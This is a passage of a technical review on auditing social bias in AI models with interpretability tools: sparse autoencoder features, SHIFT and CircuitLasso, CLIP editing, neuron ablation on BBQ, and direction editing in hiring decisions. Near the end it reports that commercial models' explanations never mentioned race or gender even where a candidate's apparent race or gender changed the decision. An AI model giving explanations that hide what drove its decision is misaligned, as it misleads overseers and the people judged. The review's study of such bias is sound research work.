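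Yasser and colleagues suggest that age may be spread over many heads, but they leave open the possibility that their text vectors represented age poorly. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by ablating larger groups of heads or removing the age direction from every head at once. It would also help to report how large an effect the test could have missed and to confirm that the same test detects a component already known to matter.

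## Using sparse autoencoder features when single units are mixed

When Yasser and colleagues ablated the CLIP heads chosen for age, gender bias changed more than age bias did. Such mixed components are hard to correct because removing one attribute affects others. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that represents a layer's activations with many more variables, called features, in the hope that each feature matches a single concept.

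### Why one unit responds to several concepts

A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is usually called "polysemantic". *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) calls the earlier explanation, that a layer has fewer units than concepts, the superposition hypothesis.

A layer with two units might represent three concepts, with female pronouns moving the activations along (1, 0), hospitals along (0, 1) and universities along (−0.6, −0.8). Unit 1 then rises for female pronouns and falls for universities, so it is polysemantic. But if a text contains only one of the three concepts, the two activations together identify it. Any single text involves very few of the concepts a language model represents, so the model can represent more concepts than it has units and only occasionally confuse them.

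### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the layer's activations. The encoder (the first line) turns them into feature activations h, and the decoder (the second line) turns h into x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to λ times the sum of the feature activations, so training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features.

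For the two-unit layer, suppose the rows of W_E and the columns of W_D are the three concept directions, and the biases are zero:

| Text contains | x | h (pronouns, hospital, university) | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| University | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Both | (0.8, −1.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.8) | (0.32, −0.64) |

The autoencoder recovers each concept perfectly when it appears alone. When both appear, their directions partly cancel, so the right features activate too weakly. The squared error is then 1.15. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1.31, compared with 0.2 for each text with only one concept.

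Training the sparse autoencoder doesn't require concept labels. A person or a language model names the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them, much as they would name single units.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to correct a classifier whose training data offered no way to tell the right cue from the wrong one. They took only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then applied a method they call SHIFT:

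1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of each layer's main parts into features, with 64 features for every unit.
2. Estimate how much the classifier depends on each feature, using the same skewed biographies.
3. Have a person inspect the important features and judge which are irrelevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the skewed biographies with those features still at zero.

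For step 2, let m be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession. A higher m means a worse prediction. Setting a feature with activation h to zero changes m by roughly

effect ≈ (average gradient of m with respect to h) × (0 − h)

where the average covers ten points between zero and the actual activation. If h is 2 and the average gradient is −0.3, removing the feature would raise m by about 0.6. This approximation avoids a separate ablation for each of many thousands of features.

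The search found 67 important features. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each one, along with the words whose probability it changed, and judged 55 irrelevant. Many of these promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
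|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An answer "matches gender" if it is "nurse" for a woman or "professor" for a man. A classifier that ignored gender would give matching answers 50% of the time. The first two figures for the original classifier imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but about 24.5% for female professors and male nurses.

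Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with single units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For the row in the table, they instead used gender labels on the balanced data to find the 55 units that mattered most for predicting gender. SHIFT did far better without access to those labels, which is strong evidence that features are better than units for editing this model. However, the two rows also differ in that the researchers set features to zero but set units to their average values.

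The experiment is less convincing as evidence that SHIFT can find an unknown bias. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the spurious attribute in advance, but the people judging the features had designed the dataset and knew the attribute was gender. An auditor who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55 features.

### Scoring autoencoders automatically

Having a person read dozens of features is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first replaced the person with a language model. They also tried a cheaper method that needs no judge, and *SAEBench* uses this second method. It trains a linear probe to recognise gender, then ranks each feature by

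(d · p) × (average activation for women − average activation for men)

where d is the feature's direction and p is the probe's list of weights. If d · p is 0.5 and the feature averages 3 for women and 1 for men, it scores 1. The test removes the features with the largest scores, ignoring minus signs, from a classifier trained on skewed data. It then measures accuracy on balanced data and computes

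score = (ablated − base) / (oracle − base)

"Base" is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, "ablated" is its accuracy afterwards, and "oracle" is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. If these are 0.60, 0.81 and 0.95, the score is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.6, meaning ablation closed 60% of the gap between base and oracle accuracy.

Because the score uses average accuracy, it can overstate how complete a correction is. Calculated from the results of Marks and colleagues, the score is 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining and 0.44 for unit ablation, but with worst-group accuracy it falls to 0.76 and 0.25. The test also uses gender labels to choose the features, so it measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates gender and provides little evidence about whether an auditor would have noticed gender without the labels.

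Karvonen and colleagues ran *SAEBench* on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. Ablating 20 features usually worked best with Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time. For most other designs, scores fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, even though the larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the largest or most accurate autoencoder is best for removing a bias. The ranking also depends on the model, since Matryoshka autoencoders didn't have this advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M.

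### A faster search with CircuitLasso

SHIFT's search has to run gradients back through the language model. In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed CircuitLasso, which needs only the recorded feature activations. To debias a classifier, it fits a weight for each feature in one layer by minimising

prediction loss(y, a · h) + λ‖a‖₁

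where y is the profession and a is the list of weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender, as in SHIFT.

On the same task, CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds for Pythia-70M, and SHIFT took 257.6. For Gemma-2-9B, which is more than 100 times larger, CircuitLasso took 107.4 seconds and SHIFT took 908.4. These times exclude the time a person spends reading the selected features, which is probably much longer. CircuitLasso probably saves little of that reading time, because it selected 41 to 59 features and SHIFT selected 49 to 71.

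Worst-group accuracy was similar for the two methods:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

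Without retraining, both methods did much worse on the Gemma models than on Pythia-70M. Leftover gender bias doesn't seem to be the reason, since the Gemma-2-2B classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time after SHIFT. It got the profession right 72.8% of the time. Together with the worst-group figure, these results suggest that it favoured one profession for both men and women. Zero ablation can cause this by shifting every score in the same direction, as it did in the toy bird classifier, so a new cut-off might have corrected much of the error.

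Retraining is a demanding test because the training biographies still contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could have relearned to use gender if enough information about it remained in the activations. The retrained classifiers' answers matched gender only 50.5% to 52.8% of the time, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information they could use.

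The concept bottleneck in the table is a simpler alternative. Its classifier uses only how closely the model's activations match a list of concept vectors. On Gemma-2-9B it equalled the best feature-based result, so the clear advantage that Marks and colleagues found for SHIFT in a tiny model may not hold in larger ones.

### Editing the image vectors of CLIP

To remove gender information from an image model's activations, auditors can set the autoencoder's gender features to zero and pass on the decoder's reconstruction, or they can use those features only to find a gender direction and remove it from the original activations. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, using CLIP's image vectors for CelebA.

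Select-and-Project starts with face images labelled by gender. It ranks the features by how much the distribution of their values differs between men and women, then trains a small classifier to predict gender from the top features. The gender direction is the sum of those features' encoder weights, each multiplied by the feature's weight in the classifier. Finally, the method projects each image vector to remove its component along this direction.

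They measured bias with the KL divergence between the gender mix of the images that a search returns and that of the whole dataset. It is 0 if the two are the same, and about 0.14 if a search of a balanced dataset returns 75% men. They measured usefulness by the AUC in the worst group, for the task of recognising hair colour:

| Treatment of the image vectors | KL divergence (lower is fairer) | Worst-group AUC |
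|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero the features and reconstruct | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove the direction | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove an adjusted direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Reconstruction left the worst-group AUC close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because it replaces the whole image vector and so loses everything the autoencoder fails to reproduce, along with the gender information. Projection changes the vector along one direction and keeps the rest, including details that no feature represents.

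Projection still reduced performance considerably. The adjusted version, which interpolates between encoder weights before computing the direction, kept nearly all of the original AUC but lost more than half of the fairness gain.

Bărbălau and colleagues report up to a 3.2-fold improvement in fairness over conventional use of an autoencoder. The gain looks large partly because the conventional version, which chose features with a linear probe, made searches less fair than no intervention (0.260 against 0.114, where lower is fairer). A method that edits CLIP's text vectors without an autoencoder scored 0.071, slightly better than the adjusted projection's 0.079. The best result, 0.010, came from combining the adjusted projection with BendVLM, another text-based method, which scored 0.019 alone. The features therefore seem more useful as an addition to existing methods than as a replacement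 for them.

### Turning off social features, and a revealing control

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, set features to zero but blend the result with the original. Their method, DebiasLens, trains an autoencoder on face images or captions without demographic labels. It then uses labelled examples to look for features that are active in at least 90% of one group and fall short of that level in every other group. For each group, it turns off the qualifying feature with the highest average activation. The model receives

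v′ = 0.6 v̂ + 0.4 v

where v is the original vector and v̂ is the edited reconstruction.

Max Skew measures bias in image searches and is 0 if the top 1,000 results represent every group equally. Applied to the text side of one CLIP model, DebiasLens lowered Max Skew for gender from 21.9 to 7.1 for searches with adjectives and from 33.5 to 16.2 for searches with occupations. In InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images, it cut the rate at which answers differed between men and women by 40–50%, with a modest loss in general performance.

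To check that the chosen features were responsible, An and colleagues also turned off random features on the image side of CLIP. With the edited reconstruction used in full, they got these skews:

| Bias measured | Random features off | Matching social features off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race | 57.6 | 43.5 |

The age and race features clearly did better than random ones, but the gender features did not. Gender skew was 18.8 without the autoencoder, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the vectors with reconstructions. The reconstructions also lowered accuracy on an easy ten-class image task from 99.5% to 59.1%. At the recommended blend of 0.6, accuracy was 97.5%, but the gender features still barely beat random ones (a skew of 13.9 against 14.1). A gain in fairness after editing a feature is therefore evidence about that feature only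 if the auditor also measures the effect of the reconstruction alone.

Features on the text side were more specific. Turning off the gender features there reduced gender bias and had almost no effect on age bias.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Marks and colleagues found that their autoencoders failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They avoided the damage seen in CLIP by adding the missing part back after each edit. Ablating a feature then simply subtracts its contribution:

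x′ = x − h d

This protects the model's performance, but the part added back can still contain some of the bias. In the two-unit example, the text with both concepts contained female pronouns at a strength of 2, but the feature's activation was only 0.8, so subtracting it leaves 60% of the pronoun signal. A text about a female professor is the kind of unusual case that a biased classifier gets wrong, so an auditor should measure how much of the attribute remains in each group.

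Autoencoders have no feature for some concepts. Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an autoencoder may need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (words or word fragments). They address this by training an existing autoencoder further on text from the relevant field. Starting with five examples from Bias in Bios, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text. Using the specialised autoencoders in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%.

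Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) also note in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random points. They found that pooling the features of several autoencoders worked better for removing spurious correlations than using just one. Finding no gender feature in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent gender.

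### One attribute in many features

A larger autoencoder may also split an attribute, replacing one broad feature with several narrow ones, so that removing the most obvious gender feature leaves the others influencing the model.

A related problem, absorption, is harder to notice. Any text that mentions a pig also mentions a mammal. Activating both features increases the sparsity penalty, so training can instead produce a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature that doesn't activate for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work for 95% of them and fail for an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a "woman" feature could fail to activate for "actress" or "nurse" because narrower features already cover those words. An auditor who checked only a few typical examples would probably miss these failures.

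### Labels and side effects

Feature labels are no more trustworthy than unit labels. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model judge whether features related to gender, and refined its instructions by looking at disagreements. Its agreement with their judgements was still only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An and colleagues found a "female" feature that also represented a hairstyle, and a "male" feature that also responded to the word "practice".

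Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature, so changing the feature may have effects the label doesn't suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) demonstrated this in Claude 3 Sonnet. The study tested 29 features related to social bias and politics by adding a fixed amount of each feature's direction to the model's activations. Strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

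One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, possibly because the answers dwelt too much on gender. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature did not necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. Most encouragingly, a feature for "multiple perspectives", at a strength of 5, lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

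Anthropic concluded that steering was not yet a reliable way to make targeted changes. In preliminary tests, giving the model different instructions had comparable side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a later paper on steering in general, reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An audit that reports only a lower overall bias score could miss this.

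### Features or an ordinary linear probe?

When an auditor already has examples of an attribute, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The researchers built the feature-based probes by picking the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and training a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the original activations and four other standard methods.

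For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, once with the feature-based probes among the options and once without them. Including these probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data, although they did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. They also did not meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

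Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than sparse autoencoder features on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, even though features might be expected to generalise better because each is supposed to represent a real concept. One feature chosen for detecting the phrase "living room" had a label about scientific experiments. Using only the feature with the most relevant label, instead of all eight features, improved performance on unfamiliar data by only 0.024 AUC.

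Kantamneni and colleagues found that readable autoencoder features could draw attention to spurious correlations and faulty labels in a dataset, but they then got similar results with simple methods that used no autoencoder. Bărbălau and colleagues cite another 2025 evaluation in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data.

These comparisons cover attributes that already have labels. For a known attribute such as gender, an auditor should therefore start with a probe or a concept activation vector, which takes fewer resources and is at least as accurate. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody has identified the bias, because it gives the auditor a list of candidate features to read, as in SHIFT.

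## Locating social bias inside language models

SHIFT corrected classifiers, which choose between fixed labels. Chatbots and hiring assistants write text, so an auditor has no single class score to test and must first decide what counts as a biased output. Some studies compare the probabilities a model gives to particular next words, such as "he" and "she". Others ask the model questions and count its answers.

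To define a concept for a language model, auditors write pairs of prompts (the texts that the model receives) that differ in one demographic word. One prompt might begin "The Christian was applying for the job", and the other would have "Muslim" in the same place. Everything else is identical, so any difference in activations comes from that word, whereas photographs of women and men usually differ in other ways too.

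### Ambiguous and disambiguated questions

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias, including age, gender and religion. In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is who is bad at maths, and the model can choose the girl, the boy or an answer such as "not known". This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is "not known". The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Other versions reverse the roles or ask who is good at maths, so that a model that tends to answer "the girl" whatever the question doesn't look biased.

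The bias score for disambiguated questions is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply s by (1 − accuracy), because biased answers do more harm when they are frequent. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, choosing "not known" 40 times, the stereotyped person 45 times and the other person 15 times. Then s = 2 × 45/60 − 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. Subtracting 15 from 45 and dividing by all 100 questions gives the same result.

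Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Stereotyped answers on some questions can cancel out anti-stereotyped answers on others, and a model that picks people at random will also score about zero.

### Causal mediation analysis in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a language model's response to gender passes through a given component. They borrowed the method from research on cause and effect, where researchers might use it to test whether a drug works directly or through the aspirin that patients take for its side effects.

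They tested GPT-2 on prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 31.5% to 2.4%, or 13.1. The total effect of the change is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. For any component, Vig and colleagues then define two further effects:

- The direct effect is the change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse" but the component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
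- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have for "man".

If the second swap raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect is 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. The replacement value comes from a real sentence, whereas ablation requires the auditor to choose between zero and the average.

Across 2,873 prompts, the average total effect in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 was 112.3. It was 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model acquired its response to gender in training. Changing the most important 4% of units had as much effect as changing all of them, partly because many of the others had the opposite effect. More than half of that 4% were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each word.

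To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared a continuation that fits the nurse with one that fits the farmer. Changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the six most important heads were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Results were less consistent for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words.

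These effects measure sensitivity to gender, which includes more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "The man said that". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the units that Vig and colleagues found may therefore carry the ordinary meaning of "man".

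Newer models show the same difficulty. *GKnow* (2026) studies how gender stereotypes and factual gender are entangled. In its experiments, ablating the most important units made personal pronouns less likely, but ablating only the units specific to stereotyped prompts did not change the models' final predictions.

### Ranking units by their response to demographic words

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for bias-carrying units in three small language models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which saw a lot of Spanish in training. They wrote 70 pairs of prompts in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. Each unit gets a score for each category:

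BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation for prompt 1 − mean activation for prompt 2|

The means cover all tokens in a prompt. If a unit averages 2.0 and 1.4 on one pair, and 1.0 and 1.8 on another, its score is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. The two differences have opposite signs, but this doesn't affect the score because it uses absolute values.

The average score was highest in the last layer for every model, language and category. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias is concentrated there. But the score doesn't adjust for how large a unit's activations usually are, so larger activations in the last layer could produce the same pattern.

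They then set the highest-scoring units to zero and ran BBQ again. These are the bias scores on questions about religion after they removed the top units for religion:

| Model | Units set to zero | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | none | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
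| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In both models, the effect on ambiguous questions changed direction as more units were removed. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the score having no sign, so a unit can score high whether it strengthens a stereotype or suppresses it. Removing units changed the models' generated text just as unpredictably. Removing five race units from Llama-3.2-1B changed a police officer's words to a Black man from "I'm going to shoot you" to "I'm going to have to search you". Removing the same units also added neighbours who "started to hate them" to a story about a Latino family.

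Martra and colleagues propose writing pairs of prompts in which one is known to produce the biased response, so that the score can be positive or negative. They cite a study of BERT that chose units by their contribution to stereotyped completions. In that study, removing one to three units per stereotype consistently made those completions less likely.

The method used to choose units can greatly affect how much silencing them reduces bias. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), silencing units chosen by a method called IG² reduced BBQ bias by 22% to 85%, depending on the model, while silencing units chosen by another method, APE, reduced it by 1% to 20%.

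Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on five tests of general ability after Martra and colleagues removed at most 40 of its 131,072 units. They conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. The evidence for this is weak, because removing almost any 40 units might have done as little harm. They report no comparison with removing random units, so it is also unclear whether the changes in bias were unusual.

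### Redundant or unimportant?

One unit in Llama-3.2-1B had a BiasScore for religion 32% above the next highest. Setting it to zero raised the overall BBQ bias score by 0.12 percentage points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 0.07 on disambiguated ones. Five of nine sample texts didn't change. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensates. A simpler explanation is that the unit responds strongly to religious words but has little influence on the answers. BiasScore measures only activations, so it can't show whether a unit affects the answers.

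The overall BBQ score is a poor test of either explanation because only about 2% of the questions concern religion. The religion scores are a better test, but the numbers are small. The scores are consistent with 600 ambiguous questions, in which case stereotyped answers outnumbered the opposite ones by 32 before the unit was removed and by 30 afterwards. A single answer changing from the stereotyped one to the opposite one could account for this difference.

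Removing five units together reduced the surplus from 32 to 22, five times the effect of removing this one alone. Five small, independent effects would produce this result, although nobody measured the other four units individually. If other units were compensating for this one, removing several together should have a much larger effect than the sum of removing each alone.

The unit's position is a stronger argument against compensation. It is in the last of the model's 16 layers, in the final block of units before the output. Units in that block work in parallel, so removing one does not change the others, and no later layer can compensate because only a final rescaling follows. The self-repair that researchers have seen elsewhere is therefore almost impossible here.

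Other units could still be redundant in a weaker sense if they already push towards the same answers. An auditor could check this by multiplying the unit's activation by its outgoing weights to see how much it adds to each answer's score. A large contribution that rarely changes the answer would suggest redundancy, while a small one would mean the unit matters little. Until someone does this, the simpler explanation, that the unit matters little, fits the evidence better.

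Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of single units in GPT-2 added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all units together. Much of this gap may come from the measure rather than from redundancy, because the effects are changes in a ratio, and these multiply when combined. If 400 units each raise the ratio by 1%, their separate effects add up to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54.

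Stereotypes may correspond to directions spread over many units rather than to single units. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), ablating single units reduced the likelihood of stereotyped text by at most 0.03%, although probes identified biased activations with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama 3.2. The paper attributes the small effect of ablation partly to redundancy and suggests such directions as another explanation.

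### Units that hold bias back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN Debias*, looked for units that help a model avoid biased answers. Each unit is one column of the attention matrices in a layer, which determine what a head attends to and what information it passes on. They measured a unit's response to a question by setting its column to zero and calculating how far the layer's output moved.

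For each kind of bias, they took ten questions that the model had answered with a stereotype and ten that it had answered without one. They wanted units that respond similarly to questions with the same outcome and differently to questions with different outcomes. For one question, let w be the average difference between the unit's response to it and its responses to the others with the same outcome. Let b be the average difference from its responses to questions with the other outcome. The published score is the average over questions of

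−log [ e^(w/τ) / (e^(w/τ) + e^(b/τ)) ]

where τ controls how sharply the score reacts to differences. Zhang and colleagues select the units with the lowest scores, but the formula as printed gives good candidates high ones. With τ = 1, a unit with w = 1 and b = 3 scores 2.13, while a unit that doesn't distinguish the outcomes (w = b) scores 0.69. Putting a minus sign before each w and b would lower the first score to 0.13 and leave the second unchanged. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reusing the method should check the code.

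They compared their selection with four others: random units from the same layers and matrices, units with the largest weights, units that respond strongly to biased questions, and units whose average response differs most between outcomes. They tuned each method's settings on one part of BBQ and tested on another. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always a version of "can't answer":

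| Units set to zero | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 63.0% | 59.9% | 68.5% |
| Largest weights | 60.9% | 34.9% | 21.0% |
| Strong response to biased questions | 12.2% | 12.0% | 40.6% |
| Largest difference between outcomes | 7.0% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| Selected by Zhang and colleagues | 4.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

The selected units, less than 2% of each model's parameters, clearly matter for these questions. But removing them also cut performance on disambiguated BBQ questions and tests of knowledge and reasoning by an average of 32.7%. The loss was 41.9% for the units with the largest difference between outcomes and 31.1% for those that respond strongly to biased questions. The selection is therefore more specific to ambiguous questions than the alternatives, but far from specific to bias.

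Choosing at random between three options would give 33% accuracy, so the edited models had almost stopped answering "can't answer". Unlike the BBQ bias score, accuracy doesn't show whether they chose the stereotyped person or the other one instead. Perhaps the units support a general tendency to decline when information is missing. Consistent with this, removing units found with gender questions lowered accuracy for every other kind of bias, and in Mistral-7B it lowered accuracy more than removing the units found for those biases did.

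Zhang and colleagues then trained only the selected units on BBQ questions and left the rest of the model unchanged. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 71.3% to 97.6% across the three models, with no loss of general ability. Training the units with the largest weights instead also gave 97.6%, so the selection method had no advantage over that simpler choice on this test.

The selection method helped more when the researchers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Average accuracy was then 91.5% with the selected units and 86.6% with the largest-weight units. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, reached 90.6% but trained three to seven times as many parameters. The researchers did not report results for training random units.

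### Heads chosen for unfair answers

An audit of attention heads supports the idea that some methods for locating bias find a model's tendency to decline to answer instead of a stereotype. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) reproduced a method that selects heads with high scores when a model gives an unfair answer but not when it gives a fair one. For questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, choosing either group counted as unfair, and declining or hedging counted as fair.

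Alam ablated four sets of such heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating three of the sets made answers slightly more unfair. Ablating the fourth appeared to reduce unfairness by 12.7 percentage points, but Alam excluded it because 31% of the model's answers had become impossible to classify, which the fairness score alone would not have shown.

Ablating heads chosen by the opposite criterion, high scores on fair answers, changed 21 answers from fair to unfair across the two models and none from unfair to fair. The test could therefore detect an effect of this size. The effect was a loss of the models' tendency to decline to answer.

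Removing random sets of heads from the same layers in Qwen gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, against an original rate of 76%, so here too one random set would not have been enough. Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than removing the selected heads. When Alam dropped a role-play instruction, Qwen's unfair answers fell from 96.7% to 18.0%. Alam used only 60 questions to choose heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, so the audit can't rule out that the method works better at full scale.

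### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

The most promising results come from editing whole directions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

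When Karvonen and Marks used a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models at the time. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

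Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, using short, artificial decision scenarios instead of résumés. They divided each entry by the standard deviation of that unit's activations and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. They then moved every activation vector v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

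v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the group averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), and both units have the same standard deviation. Then u is (0.6, 0.8), the averages lie at 5 and 0 along it, and b is 2.5. The vector (5, 5) lies at 7 along u, so the edit subtracts 4.5u and leaves (2.3, 1.4), which lies at 2.5. Every other vector also ends up at 2.5, so this direction no longer separates the groups. Removing the direction would instead put every vector at 0 along u, which in this example is the second group's average. In early trials, that simpler edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

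Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. It also worked when they removed names and hinted at race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as Georgetown's or that of Howard, a historically Black university. The directions came from explicit labels and names in unrelated scenarios, so this result is good evidence that they represent more than particular names. The main results don't include a comparison with random directions.

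The side effects varied between models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With simple prompts, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. With realistic prompts, it rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in Gemma-3 12B and fell from 39.7% to 32.9% in Mistral Small 24B.

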